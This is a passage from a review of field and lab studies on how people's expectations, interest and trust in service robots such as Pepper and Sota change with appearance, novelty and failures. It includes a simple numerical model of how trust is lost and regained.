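Researchers have several names for this kind of mismatch. *Expecting the Expected*, which offers designers a way to classify people's expectations of robots, calls it "expectation discrepancy". Two older ideas predict more specifically what users will do.

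Komatsu and Yamada, in *Adaptation gap hypothesis* (2011), define the adaptation gap as what a person thinks a robot can do after using it, minus what they expected beforehand. They predict that most people will feel let down and stop using the robot if the gap is negative, keep using it if the gap is positive, and regard it as just an instrument if the gap is zero. The adaptation gap differs from the expectation gap because it compares two beliefs. For example, a customer who never notices that a robot's directions are wrong has an expectation gap but no adaptation gap.

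Komatsu and Yamada tested the idea on 20 Japanese students playing a treasure-hunting video game. In each of 100 rounds, a gold coin lay under one of three hills, and a robot beside the player suggested which. Ten students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which barked once, twice or three times. The other ten had a robot made from Lego's MindStorms kit, which beeped. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots so that their suggestions were right 60% of the time.

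The type of robot made no significant difference to what students expected, to their impressions of it or to their scores. Their impressions did change with the sign of the gap (one student had a gap of zero and is left out here):

| | Positive gap (9 students) | Negative gap (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ability | 42.6% | 68.7% |
| Perceived ability afterwards | 63.4% | 51.0% |
| Robot's true success rate | 60% | 60% |
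| Change in impression score (maximum 63) | about +4.9 | about −3.4 |

If the students meant these percentages as the share of suggestions that would be right, we can compare them with the share that actually were. Students with a negative gap started about nine points too high and finished nine points too low, so disappointment seems to have turned overtrust into undertrust. Part of that swing comes from how the researchers grouped the students, since selecting students whose ratings fell naturally picks out people who ended with low ratings.

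The impression score also mixes liking with trust. It comes from a "liking" scale, but one of the scale's seven statements is "I can leave the important tasks to this agent", and another is about confidence in the agent.

Judging by their game scores, the students probably rejected good advice fairly often, whichever robot gave it. A coin was worth one point in the first 80 rounds and ten in the last 20. A player who always followed the robot could expect about 168 points, but the students averaged about 142.

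The experiment had only ten students per robot, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of appearance, and neither robot looked human. Still, the result fits poorly with the view that expectations follow directly from looks. Komatsu and Yamada concluded that students' ideas about the robots varied widely, and that designers should also consider the robot's task and its relationship with the user. Komatsu nevertheless told Scientific American's *Friend or fridge*, a sponsored feature, that the more human robots look, the more people expect them to behave like humans.

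*Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?* (Moore, 2016) describes the habitability gap, a collapse in usability as machines let people speak more freely. Users of a simple, structured system know what they can say. More flexibility helps up to a point, but then users lose track of what the machine can handle. Moore's main example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In a survey Moore cites, 13% of respondents used such an assistant every day, while 46% had tried one once and given up. They blamed inaccuracy but also a lack of privacy, so the habitability gap can only partly explain why they stopped.

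A natural human voice makes the problem worse because it suggests that the machine can manage a full conversation. Moore recommends matching the whole design to its weakest component, so a robot that understands speech poorly should also sound like a robot. He argues that users need sustained exposure to get used to a mismatch, and that the first encounter affects whether they use the machine again. A shop robot may get only one chance with each customer. In *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022), Moore extends the rule to how a robot looks, behaves and thinks, but concedes that designers can't yet use the theory to work out what to build.

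Moore also doubted in 2016 that a machine could sustain a general conversation with a person. Language models can now do this, but a robot's other components can still fail. Sota's weak points at the bedding shop were slow replies and misheard words. Moore's rule about the weakest component therefore still applies, although language is no longer that component.

### First encounters in an airport, a city office and a festival

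*Humanoid Robot Pepper at a Belgian Chocolate Shop* (De Gauquier, Cao and colleagues, 2018) compared Pepper with a tablet kiosk at The Belgian Chocolate House in Brussels airport. Shoppers could take a chocolate quiz on either one, and Pepper had a better effect on their impressions and behaviour. *From stopping to shopping* (Brengman, De Gauquier and colleagues, 2021), which shares four authors with the first paper, also compared a humanoid robot with a tablet kiosk, probably at the same shop. Passers-by used the robot's screen 26 times as often as the tablet's, and for almost 50% longer. More people looked at the store and went in with the robot than with the tablet. On the days when the robot stood outside, the store also made more sales and customers spent more in total.

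This is good evidence that Pepper attracts more people than a tablet, but weaker evidence that its human shape is the reason, because Pepper is also bigger and much rarer than a tablet, and it moves and talks. A talking, animal-shaped robot of the same height might have done as well. The sales figures are from different days, so they may also reflect differences in who was flying.

Sales didn't rise at the bedding shop that Song and colleagues studied as they had in Brussels, although Sota got people to stop and handle the goods. When the robot stood without its display unit, 64% of those who stopped touched a nearby sample product, up from 48% with no robot. The difference in sales may have a lot to do with the goods, since travellers can buy chocolate on impulse but few people buy a mattress that way.

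*Nice surprise, more present than a machine* describes a two-day trial of Pepper at a city service point in Finland, where people go to buy bus cards or apply for construction permits. Pepper offered a quiz about local sights and a guide to the service desks. The researchers left out speech input because Pepper was poor at detecting and interpreting speech in noisy places. Pepper spoke and gestured, and customers answered by pressing buttons on the tablet on its chest.

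The trial involved 89 customers in 44 sessions. They used the quiz in 38 sessions and the guide in only nine. Most people who needed directions went to the information desk or asked somebody nearby, and only tourists seriously tried to get an answer from the robot. Yet when the researchers asked how Pepper could be useful there, many customers said it could help people find the right service. They may have been thinking of other people. The office was small and well signposted, so most customers didn't need a guide, and we can't infer from the low use that they distrusted this one.

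About a quarter of the participants approached Pepper only after a researcher asked them to. Many other customers walked briskly past with their eyes fixed ahead. The researchers call this "active ignoring" and compare it to avoiding a salesperson in the street. These customers had evidently noticed the robot, but it hadn't made them want to use it. The researchers didn't interview them, so the study's mostly warm comments come from people who were willing to stop.

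Even among those people, liking and trust didn't always go together. One man found Pepper pleasant but said he couldn't really trust it because "it's a machine". An elderly woman wanted to hug it, which shows affection but not what she thought it could do. An elderly man said its brain was wiser than a human's, although its quiz used just 15 stored questions. Another elderly woman understood its abilities best, saying it could talk only about what someone had installed in it.

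Pepper has since become much better at conversation. *First impressions of a humanoid social robot with natural language capabilities* (Herath, Busby Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports feedback from 88 visitors to an innovation festival in Canberra who had a short interaction with a Pepper equipped with ChatGPT. Their feelings were mixed. They reacted to Pepper's body and movements as well as its words, and they had expectations about personal connection and the rituals of conversation. They also paid attention to diversity and social inclusion, an issue that had come up in Finland when a customer complained that Pepper didn't speak Chinese.

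The Canberra study had no group that met Pepper without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much the language model helped. It does suggest that a robot with better language still has other expectations to meet. A visitor who gets a fluent answer may expect the robot to follow the ordinary courtesies of conversation too. The visitors had also come to an innovation festival to see new things, and customers who want to pay a bill may be less patient than they were.

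### Was the human shape at fault?

The roboticist Takayuki Furuta said that Pepper's shape makes people "expect the intelligence of a human", and he compared the shortfall to the difference between a toy car and an actual car. His argument holds only if the shape raises expectations of intelligence and Pepper's failure to meet them puts people off.

A human shape probably does raise expectations, but Pepper's promotion raised them too. When SoftBank introduced Pepper in 2014, its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said people might remember the day as historic 100, 200 or 300 years later. Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a journalist who later returned his Pepper, said he fell in love with it during Son's presentation. A plain box sold with the same promises might have disappointed him almost as much. The Iris experiment also suggests that shape isn't the only influence, since a voice and a name had an effect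 without a human shape.

The second part of Furuta's argument, that the shape puts people off, may still hold even though many more people in Brussels chose Pepper than the tablet. People choose a robot before they know what it can do, and high expectations may be exactly what attracts them. Furuta's argument depends on what happens after the first request, and a quiz hardly tests that. The robot asks the questions and the customer answers them, so nobody finds out whether it has human intelligence. In Finland, the researchers had also removed speech input, and most participants seemed content with what the study calls a "tablet with a human touch". Pepper did well in both places, but its job gave customers little chance to discover its limits.

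Acting like a person may not help a robot keep people's trust when it makes mistakes. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports on a Drexel University experiment in which Pepper's errors reduced trust and reliance whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggested that people penalized the expressive version more, apparently because they took its mistakes more like a person's misconduct than a technical fault. This partly supports Furuta, although the experiment varied Pepper's gestures, not its shape.

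People can also dislike a humanoid without having expected anything of it. During the pandemic, SoftBank sent 100 Peppers to cheer for its baseball team in a nearly empty stadium. Hirofumi Miyato, who saw them on television moving their arms in unison, told the Journal that it "felt creepy" and reminded him of a military parade. Because the robots were doing what SoftBank had sent them to do, his reaction is evidence of dislike rather than of lost trust in Pepper's abilities.

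Whether the shape was a mistake therefore depends on what the business wanted. Suppose a tablet gets ten users a day and satisfies them all, while Pepper gets 260 and disappoints half of them. Pepper has satisfied 130 people, 13 times as many as the tablet, but has given another 130 a reason not to ask it anything again. That could work very well for an airport shop with a constant supply of new travellers, but a bank that sees the same customers every month might reasonably prefer the tablet.

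Furuta said that if Pepper was meant as entertainment, it should have looked like a dog or a stuffed animal, which would have raised expectations less. But Mizuho wanted its robot to recommend financial products, and probably few customers would have asked a stuffed animal about those.

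## What happens to interest and trust when the novelty wears off

Most people who tried Pepper at the Brussels chocolate shop or the Finnish city office probably met it only once. A bank or a nursing home serves the same people month after month, and a robot's first days there can be a poor guide to later use, because many early users only want to see a robot. Those days are also a bad time to measure trust, since these users have little reason to find out whether the robot works well.

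### Wine advice for people who weren't buying wine

For three weeks, a Pepper stood beside the wine shelf in a small Jumbo supermarket in Amsterdam. Customers told it what kind of wine they wanted and how much they would pay, and it showed them three bottles on its tablet. Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues (2024), in *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?* ("Why are social robots not (yet) a success as wine advisers in the supermarket?"), report what 1,396 customers did. Split by whether the customer bought wine, their figures look like this:

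| | Bought wine | Bought no wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the robot | 44 | 221 | 265 |
| Stopped but didn't use it | 27 | 555 | 582 |
| Did neither | 151 | 398 | 549 |
| Total | 222 | 1,174 | 1,396 |

Wine buyers were about as likely as other customers to use the robot (20% versus 19%), but half as likely to stop at it (32% versus 66%). Of the 265 people who used it, 221 bought no wine. A few may have wanted a bottle but disliked the robot's suggestions, but the team concluded that most were just curious and had little or no intention of buying wine.

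The questionnaire responses were much more positive. The 131 users who filled one in scored the robot 3.81 out of 5 overall and 3.94 for trustworthiness. But they were only 9% of the customers observed, and the wine buyers who walked past weren't asked for their opinion. The trust score is especially hard to interpret because most users didn't buy wine, and those who did answered before opening the bottle. Users were probably rating how competent or honest the robot seemed.

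Groups also used the robot more than individuals did, perhaps because people out with friends or children have somebody to show it to. The team thought novelty probably explained why people used the robot without needing its service, why groups outnumbered individuals, and why survey responses were more positive than people's behaviour. They proposed that researchers check field trials for these signs, using set thresholds to decide when a novelty effect is present.

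Each sign can have other causes, though. Most wine buyers in this shop already knew which bottle they wanted, and some took the cheapest, so they might have ignored even a familiar robot. Hindriks and colleagues also suspect that people prefer human advice on matters of taste. In the team's other projects, at a garden centre and a DIY shop, customers responded better to robots that advised on things like potting soil and cleaning products. A fall in use from week to week would be more direct evidence of a novelty effect, although software faults in the first week would complicate that comparison here.

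### Stopping outside and going in

In the bedding-shop experiment, Sota on its display unit was a great success if measured by how many people stopped, but showed no benefit if measured by how many went in. Song and colleagues counted 350 more stops with it than with no robot, but in both cases only 47 stops led to someone entering the shop. Sota without the unit produced 66 entries, but with numbers this small the extra entries could easily be due to chance.

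Song and colleagues expect that fewer customers may stop as they get used to the robot, while clerks may get better at taking over from it. If the people who lose interest are mainly those who would never have gone in, the shop could lose all 350 extra stops without losing a sale. The experiment couldn't test this because it lasted only 12 days and alternated between the three set-ups. It also didn't measure whether customers trusted what Sota told them.

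### Who comes back

*Monitoring the Acceptance of a Social Service Robot in a Shopping Mall*, by Niemelä, Arvola and Aaltonen, reports the first results of a Finnish project that planned to monitor mall customers' attitudes to a robot for three years. The results come from two surveys, one about the idea of a robot in the mall and one about the robot itself. Acceptance was high, especially in the second survey. We could learn about the effect of meeting a robot by comparing the surveys, but very little about the effect of getting used to one.

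The European research project MuMMER later ran a modified Pepper beside the information desk of Ideapark, a Finnish mall, for 14 weeks, ending in January 2020. *Humanoid robots could help reboot the shopping mall experience*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, says that a survey of "key stakeholders" was broadly positive despite problems with the robot's language and vision. That result doesn't show whether ordinary shoppers were still interested in week 14.

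The robo-barista study at Heriot-Watt University offers better evidence about individuals because users had numbered loyalty cards. Lim and colleagues measured negative attitudes towards robots in general at the start and end of the six weeks. Among the 21 people who answered both times, the average hardly changed, from 2.39 to 2.40 on a five-point scale. The team also meant to ask about trust after every third drink, but it received only 12 questionnaires, from eight people, so it had a usable trust score only for the end of the study. Users who trusted the robot more also found it more useful (a correlation of 0.77), but we can't tell which came first.

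Users' comments suggest that they lost interest in the robot's conversation sooner than in its coffee. At the end, 15 of the 21 users said they would keep using the robot, though some mentioned that the coffee was free. But 29% wanted less repetition, and one objected to being told every day where to put the loyalty card. The robot also had a tiredness detector, and suggested a stronger coffee to people who looked tired. Another user suspected that the detector was random, but someone with that doubt could still rely on the robot to make a cappuccino.

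Few people came back when the researchers tried a similar robot elsewhere. *Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week trial in the bistro of a housing complex for over-50s in Stockton, England, where residents named the robot Basil. It served 44 free coffees to 32 people, only eight of whom had more than one. Staff described Basil as a "shiny new toy in the corner" and thought that residents probably wouldn't have tried it if the coffee had cost a pound.

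Novelty may explain some of this drop in use, but Basil also worked badly. The coffee machine broke down in the second week, the robot had trouble hearing people at lunchtime, and one resident tried it once and got no coffee. Others had reasons that had little to do with novelty or trust. One didn't drink much coffee, and a member of staff found it quicker to make their own, though they may still have trusted Basil to produce one eventually. Wilson and colleagues think the failures probably damaged trust, but they interviewed only five users at the end, so they can't say how much of the drop came from lost trust and how much from satisfied curiosity.

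*RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a third coffee robot, an arm at Johns Hopkins University that made coffee and used language models to chat with customers. Over the 12 days analysed, 108 customers placed 148 orders. Only 15 customers came back, but they placed 55 of the orders.

The robot answered a median of six remarks on a customer's first visit and 0.5 on return visits. On half of the return visits, it answered none. Whether the customer was alone also made a difference, as it had with the wine robot. The median was eight remarks for customers who were with somebody and two for those who were alone.

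People seem to have grown tired of talking to the robot but still wanted its coffee. One customer ordered, turned off the robot's speaker and left it off. The next day, the same customer told the robot to stop speaking, then turned the sound off again while it was replying. The customer evidently still relied on the robot to make the drink.

However, the fall in conversation may be partly due to the study's design. On six of the 12 days, the robot kept its answers short, started no small talk and ignored remarks that didn't seem meant for it. It behaved this way for all of the third week, and return visits tend to come late in a study, so it may have given returning customers less to respond to. The same problem affects the number of orders, which had a median of 13.5 on the chatty days and eight on the others. Also, three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits, so the figures for return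 visits depend heavily on their habits.

### Regular customers at the bakery

At a bakery in Osaka, regular customers became more responsive to the robot as they got to know it. Song, Baba and colleagues (2024), in *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, put a Sota near the entrance on Fridays and Saturdays for six months. It recommended six of the shop's more than 50 kinds of bread. As customers left, a researcher asked how often they came, how many times they had met the robot, and whether they had bought any of the breads it recommended. The team collected 378 usable answers. These are the shares who had bought a recommended bread:

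| | First meeting | Second or third meeting | More than three meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly customers | 8% | 33% | 48% |
| Less frequent customers | 27% | 25% | 27% |

Among people visiting the shop for the first time, the share was 23%. Weekly customers also rated the robot more highly after repeated meetings, including for intelligence and usefulness, while less frequent customers' opinions didn't change. The weekly customers had rated it lower than other customers did at their first meeting, perhaps because they already had favourite breads and saw little need for advice.

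Buying a recommended bread is a form of reliance, so reliance seems to have grown with exposure among the regulars. But each customer answered only once, so the figures compare different people. Regulars who disliked the robot may have started shopping on other days, leaving mostly people who liked it in the last column. We also can't tell how many people would have bought those breads anyway without sales figures for the days when the robot wasn't there.

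The biggest difference from Pepper is that a voice actor operated this Sota remotely and spoke for it. Software raised the pitch of her voice, and the team presented the robot to customers as autonomous. It could hold a proper conversation, unlike the Sota at the bedding shop, which paused and misheard people. The study is therefore good evidence that regular customers can stay interested in a capable robot, but much weaker evidence about the robots that shops could rent.

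The bakery robot was also useful. In the evenings the shop discounted leftover bread, and the discount rules varied slightly from day to day. Regular customers often assumed they knew the rules and brought the wrong bread to the counter. They couldn't put it back for hygiene reasons, so they had to pay full price. Sota explained the day's rules, and staff said fewer people made this mistake as a result. These customers had trusted their own experience too much, and the robot helped correct that.

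Other studies also suggest that useful functions keep people's interest longer than entertainment does. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) found that families used a home robot less as the novelty wore off, but that use of its main activities fell less than use of extras such as jokes and dances. Many of the children expected to keep using the main activities. Dutch researchers conclude in Retail Insiders' *Sociale robots in de winkel* ("Social robots in the shop") that robots work well in large, spacious shops for simple tasks and functional products, and less well for personal advice.

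Good enough conversation may help too. Kang, Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human–Robot Interactions*, had 68 students talk once with Nadine, a humanoid robot that uses a language model. Students found Nadine more pleasant and less creepy after the conversation, but these changes didn't independently predict whether they wanted to talk to it again. How interesting they found the conversation did predict this, as did how natural they found it, though less strongly. The study measured students' intentions, and the poor return rate in Stockton is a reason to be cautious about those.

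The evidence for personalisation is weaker. The Heriot-Watt robot remembered people's usual drinks, but users still complained of repetition. RoboCafé was meant to recognise returning customers by their email addresses, but did so on only 16 of the 40 return visits, largely because people typed nonsense. Its most frequent customer typed different nonsense each time and was always greeted as a newcomer, but still came on 12 days.

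### Lost interest and lost trust

People may stop using a robot because they have lost trust in it, but also because they are bored, as Ittokai's residents seem to have been, have learned what they needed to know, or never needed it. Suppose a shopper at first believes that a robot's directions are right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. After ten weeks, the shopper has learned the true figure, so their trust has fallen to the correct level. They have also learned where everything is, so they stop asking. In the shop's records, this looks the same as a customer giving up on the robot.

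The studies can be compared by what they found about interest, anthropomorphism and trust:

| Study | Length and sample | Interest | Anthropomorphism | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine robot | 3 weeks; 1,396 observed, 131 surveyed | Mostly curiosity; change unknown | No result | 3.94 out of 5, asked once |
| Finnish mall surveys | First two surveys of a planned 3 years | High acceptance; change unknown | No result | No result |
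| Heriot-Watt robo-barista | 6 weeks; 21 of 53 finished | 15 of 21 would continue | 18 of 21 called it a tool, asked at the end | 4.9 out of 7, at the end |
| Stockton robo-barista | 5 weeks; 32 users | 8 users had more than one coffee | No clear result | No score |
| Osaka bakery | 6 months; 378 surveyed | Rose among weekly customers | Rated intelligence rose among weekly customers | Not asked |
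| RoboCafé | 12 days; 108 customers | Less talk on return visits | No result | Not measured |
| Bedding shop | 12 days; about 62,000 passers-by | More stops, no clear rise in entries | No result | Not measured |

These studies give fairly good evidence that curiosity fades, at least when the robot has little to offer. They give almost no evidence about whether trust fades with it, because none of them compared the same people's trust in a robot before and after the novelty wore off. The evidence on anthropomorphism is hardly better. At Heriot-Watt, most users saw the robot as a tool by the end and only two referred to it by name, but nobody had asked them at the start. The bakery customers came to think Sota was more intelligent, but this is also ambiguous, because people can think a machine is intelligent without thinking it is human.

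The missing measurements wouldn't be hard to make. Researchers could ask people who have stopped using a robot whether they would go to it if they needed directions, and how often they think its directions are right. A bored but well-calibrated customer would estimate its accuracy about right, while one who had lost too much trust would underestimate it.

### How long a study needs to be

The time since a robot arrived matters less than how often each person has used it. The bakery team made this point about its own study, and it greatly affects how long a study needs to run. Sota worked two days a week, so a customer who came once a week, on no particular day, would have needed about 14 weeks to meet it four times. Six months was enough for that customer, but someone who came once a month would have needed more than a year.

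Customers probably take longer to calibrate their trust in a robot than to get bored with it. Suppose again that a robot is right 70% of the time, and that customers notice every mistake. About a quarter of them will have heard only correct answers after four questions, and could easily think the robot perfect, but only 3% will after ten. Ten uses is therefore a reasonable minimum for a study of trust, though customers who miss some of the mistakes would need more. Ten uses would take about ten weeks for somebody who uses the robot weekly, and ten months for a bank customer who visits monthly. By this standard the Stockton trial was much too short, since nobody there had more than four coffees.

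Longer studies bring other problems because the robot may change while they run. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), which followed blind people using a navigation robot over three weeks, notes that changing a technology can set off a new burst of interest. Updates can also change a robot's reliability, as when Pepper's share of correct answers at the Aeon mall nearly doubled in under two months. Researchers therefore need to record the robot's performance throughout the study to know whether a change in trust was justified.

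Opinions can also recover. Lim and colleagues cite a study of home robots in which users' experience got worse at first and then improved, so a trial that ended during the dip would have given too pessimistic a result. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter followed 30 households with a robot vacuum cleaner for six months and made 149 visits, about five per household. That much follow-up is a lot of work, but it lets researchers see what people do after the first weeks. An airport shop needs much less follow-up, because most of its customers will always be new to the robot.

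A study of any length also has to keep in touch with people who stop using the robot, since they are the most likely to have lost interest or trust.

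## How failures lower trust and how far it recovers

If a robot is right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of its users will have seen it fail by their tenth question. How much trust they lose depends on what went wrong. They need to see further successes to regain that trust, but many customers never do because they have stopped using the robot.

### What the customer sees go wrong

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies and divided failures into two groups. Technical failures come from the robot's hardware or software, while interaction failures come from its dealings with people and its surroundings. Engineers need this distinction, but customers can rarely make it. A silent robot may have crashed or may not have heard the question. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research suggesting that even trained roboticists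 often can't tell the cause of a failure from its symptoms. *Helping or watching it happen* points out that ordinary users often have only the robot's visible behaviour and their own expectations to go on.

For the study of trust, it is therefore more useful to sort failures by what the customer sees. Most of the symptoms that Honig and Oron-Gilad list fit into four groups:

| What the customer sees | Example | What the customer may conclude |
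|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Pepper stopped in the middle of nursing-home exercises | It could stop again, whatever I ask it to do |
| Misheard speech | The Stockton robo-barista had trouble hearing people at lunchtime | It doesn't work in a noisy room, or doesn't understand me |
| Wrong or useless answer | Fabio sent a shopper looking for beer to "the alcohol section" | I should check what it says |
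| Social blunder | Pepper came back from repair and greeted its owner as a stranger | It isn't as much like a person as it seemed |

Fabio was working as its programmers intended, but Honig and Oron-Gilad would still count its answer as a failure if the shopper saw it as one. They rate a failure's severity both by its effect on the robot's functioning and by its effect on people's willingness to use the robot again. Pepper's "Nice to meet you!" hardly affected how it worked, but its owner had bought it for companionship and may have minded the greeting more than a mechanical fault.

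Almost all the experiments in the review used technical failures, and only a few used social blunders. Robots mishear speech so often in public places that some researchers design their trials to avoid the problem. In *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021), Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues had a Sota robot talk to passers-by in Osaka without listening to their replies, because the mall was too noisy for it to recognise speech. Trials like this can't measure how much trust a robot loses by mishearing people.

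### How much trust one failure costs

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured trust by asking people to bet on a robot. The 326 online participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they staked $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The team combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). A single failure changed the average score as follows:

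| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence that these failures differ is weak, since the result narrowly missed the team's significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for trust calibration, because people seem to have rated the robot less harshly when it did the wrong thing smoothly, even though it left the bottle on the table every time. Of those who saw it throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had done its job. Viewers also had trouble telling the failures apart. When asked whether the robot had physical difficulty moving the bottle, 29% gave an answer that didn't match the failure they had seen.

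A shop robot that freezes might therefore lose more trust than one that fluently sends people to the wrong aisle. However, *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which logic failures often damaged trust more than other kinds did, and Violette and colleagues cite a study that found no difference between bungled actions and wrong ones. Which kind of failure lowers trust more probably depends on the task. Someone watching a robot arm may give it credit for a firm grip, but a shopper who asks for directions only cares about the answer.

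In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tracked trust over a longer series of successes and failures. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two pictures they had seen before. After they gave a first answer, an automated aid recommended one of the pictures, and they could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by about four or five points on average, while a correct one raised it by one or two.

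Trust also changed more when the aid's advice changed the person's answer. Participants who gave up a right answer on the aid's advice lost 5.0 points of trust, compared with 3.7 for those who ignored the bad advice and stayed right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if it led someone to fix a mistake, but by only 1.2 if they already had the answer. If shoppers behave the same way, a robot that gives wrong directions will lose more trust from a customer who follows them than from a regular who knows better. It will also gain less trust from regulars when its directions are correct.

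### A model of losing and regaining trust

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what happens when failures count for more than successes. Let T be a customer's trust, from 0 to 1. After a success, T rises by a(1 − T), a fixed share of the distance to complete trust. After a failure, T falls by bT, a fixed share of the customer's current trust.

Suppose that a is 0.1, b is 0.4 and the customer starts with trust of 0.8. One failure lowers trust by 0.32, to 0.48. The next success adds a tenth of the 0.52 gap between that and the maximum of 1, which brings trust to 0.532, and each later success adds a little less. After nine successes, trust is still just under 0.8, so it takes ten to make up for one failure.

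The model also gives the level at which trust settles over many uses. If the robot's reliability is p, a share p of its attempts succeed and a share 1 − p fail. The average change in trust per use is therefore

pa(1 − T) − (1 − p)bT.

Trust stops drifting up or down when this equals zero. Solving for T gives the settling level:

T* = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

For a robot that is right 90% of the time, T* is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or 0.69. A customer who sees every error therefore still trusts the robot about 21 percentage points too little, even after hundreds of uses. If a and b were equal, T* would equal p and the customer would be calibrated on average, so the undertrust comes entirely from giving failures more weight than successes. A customer who missed some of the errors would settle at a higher level of trust.

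Yang and colleagues gave separate groups an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, so their results are a useful check on the model:

| Reliability | Settling level in the model | Average trust after 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37% | 56.6 out of 100 |
| 80% | 50% | 73.8 out of 100 |
| 90% | 69% | 81.6 out of 100 |

In all three groups, trust ended below reliability, as the model predicts, but the gap was much smaller than predicted. To match these figures, b would have to be about 1.4 to 2 times a, instead of four times. We also can't be sure that these participants undertrusted the aid, because the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, and someone who chose 82 may not have meant that the aid was right 82% of the time.

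The model also predicts too slow a recovery, at least for people who have just met a robot. In Violette and colleagues' experiment, the average score after one failure and two successes was above its starting point for every type of failure. The viewers had no experience of the robot beforehand, so two successes in three attempts gave them a decent reason to prefer it to a coin toss. A customer who has used a robot for months without trouble might react differently to its first failure. Even in this experiment, people whose first video showed only a failure ended with a lower average score than people whose first video included a success (3.88 versus 4.58), although the second group had also seen one more success.

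### Early and late failures

When a failure happens can matter as much as whether it happens. Suppose two customers each start with trust of 0.8 and use the robot ten times, with one failure. In the model, their trust looks like this:

| | Trust after the tenth use | Average trust over the ten uses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails on the first use | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Robot fails on the last use | 0.55 | 0.85 |

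The customer who saw the early failure trusted the robot less for most of the time, and so had more chances to ignore good advice. A questionnaire at the end would not measure this, so the late failure would seem to have done more harm.

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a real robot in which early drops in reliability lowered trust, but the usual questionnaire after the task did not show the loss. Most of the trials of shop and café robots measured trust only at the end, if at all, so they could easily have missed the effect of failures in the first week.

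Desai and colleagues also found a delay between a change in people's trust and a change in how much control they give the machine, which Yanco, Desai and colleagues (2016) call inertia in *Methods for Developing Trust Models for Intelligent Systems*. A business that tracks only how often customers use its robot might therefore notice a loss of trust late. Usage can also change for reasons other than trust. In the 2013 experiment, when the robot showed how confident it was, people changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it.

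In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues' *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), drops in a robot's reliability affected participants' trust in it and how well they thought they had done. Their trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Participants were operating the robot, a much more active role than asking one for directions, but a customer whose question a robot mishears might still blame their own accent or the noise and think no worse of the robot.

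Early good performance doesn't guarantee that trust will survive later failures. Schaefer (2016), in *Measuring Trust in Human Robot Interactions*, showed 81 students a simulated military robot that detected every target in one video and only a quarter of them in the next. Trust rose after the first video but ended below its original level after this drastic fall in reliability. All the students saw the videos in the same order, so the study can't show whether the perfect start reduced or increased the loss of trust.

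### Customers who stop asking

Participants in a laboratory have to continue after a failure. Those in Yang and colleagues' study saw all 40 recommendations, however little they trusted the aid. A shopper can stop asking a robot for help, and then has no further experience with it that could restore trust.

Suppose that customers in the model ask the robot only while their trust is at least 0.5. Someone who starts at 0.8 and sees a failure on the first use drops to 0.48 and never asks again. A failure on the second use has the same effect, because one success doesn't raise trust enough to keep it from falling below 0.5. So with a robot that is 90% reliable, 19% of customers stop asking after one or two uses. With a robot that is 73% reliable, like the Pepper at the Aeon mall by late September 2017, 47% do. In both cases, the customers who stop trust the robot less than its reliability warrants.

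Undertrust can be harder to correct than overtrust, because a customer who trusts a robot too much keeps using it and has more chances to notice its mistakes, while one who has given up on it doesn't see later improvements. This makes it risky to launch a robot early and improve it through software updates in a place with regular customers.

The assumption that people leave after one failure is deliberately harsh. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure by a robot guiding people, but people sometimes follow a robot even after seeing it fail. Whether a customer leaves also depends on the alternatives. If a member of staff is nearby, even a small loss of trust may be enough to make the customer leave.

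### Apologies, explanations and promises

Trust repair is an act meant to restore trust after a failure. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common strategies. An apology expresses regret, a denial shifts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives the cause, and a promise commits the robot to doing better. Experiments on these strategies have had mixed results, possibly because the experiments differed in the timing of the repair, the severity of the failure and how often the robot had failed before.

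In *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021) tested whether a robot's shape affects how well such repairs work. In a pilot study, 96 people rated a humanoid robot as warmer than a machine-like one, but not significantly more competent. Choi and colleagues therefore expected people to be less satisfied with a humanoid than with a machine-like robot after inattentive service, but not after a wrong order. They asked 205 people to imagine one of these failures in a restaurant. After inattentive service, people were less satisfied with the humanoid than with the machine-like one (2.46 versus 3.05), but the difference was only marginally significant. After a wrong order, the robot's shape made no significant difference.

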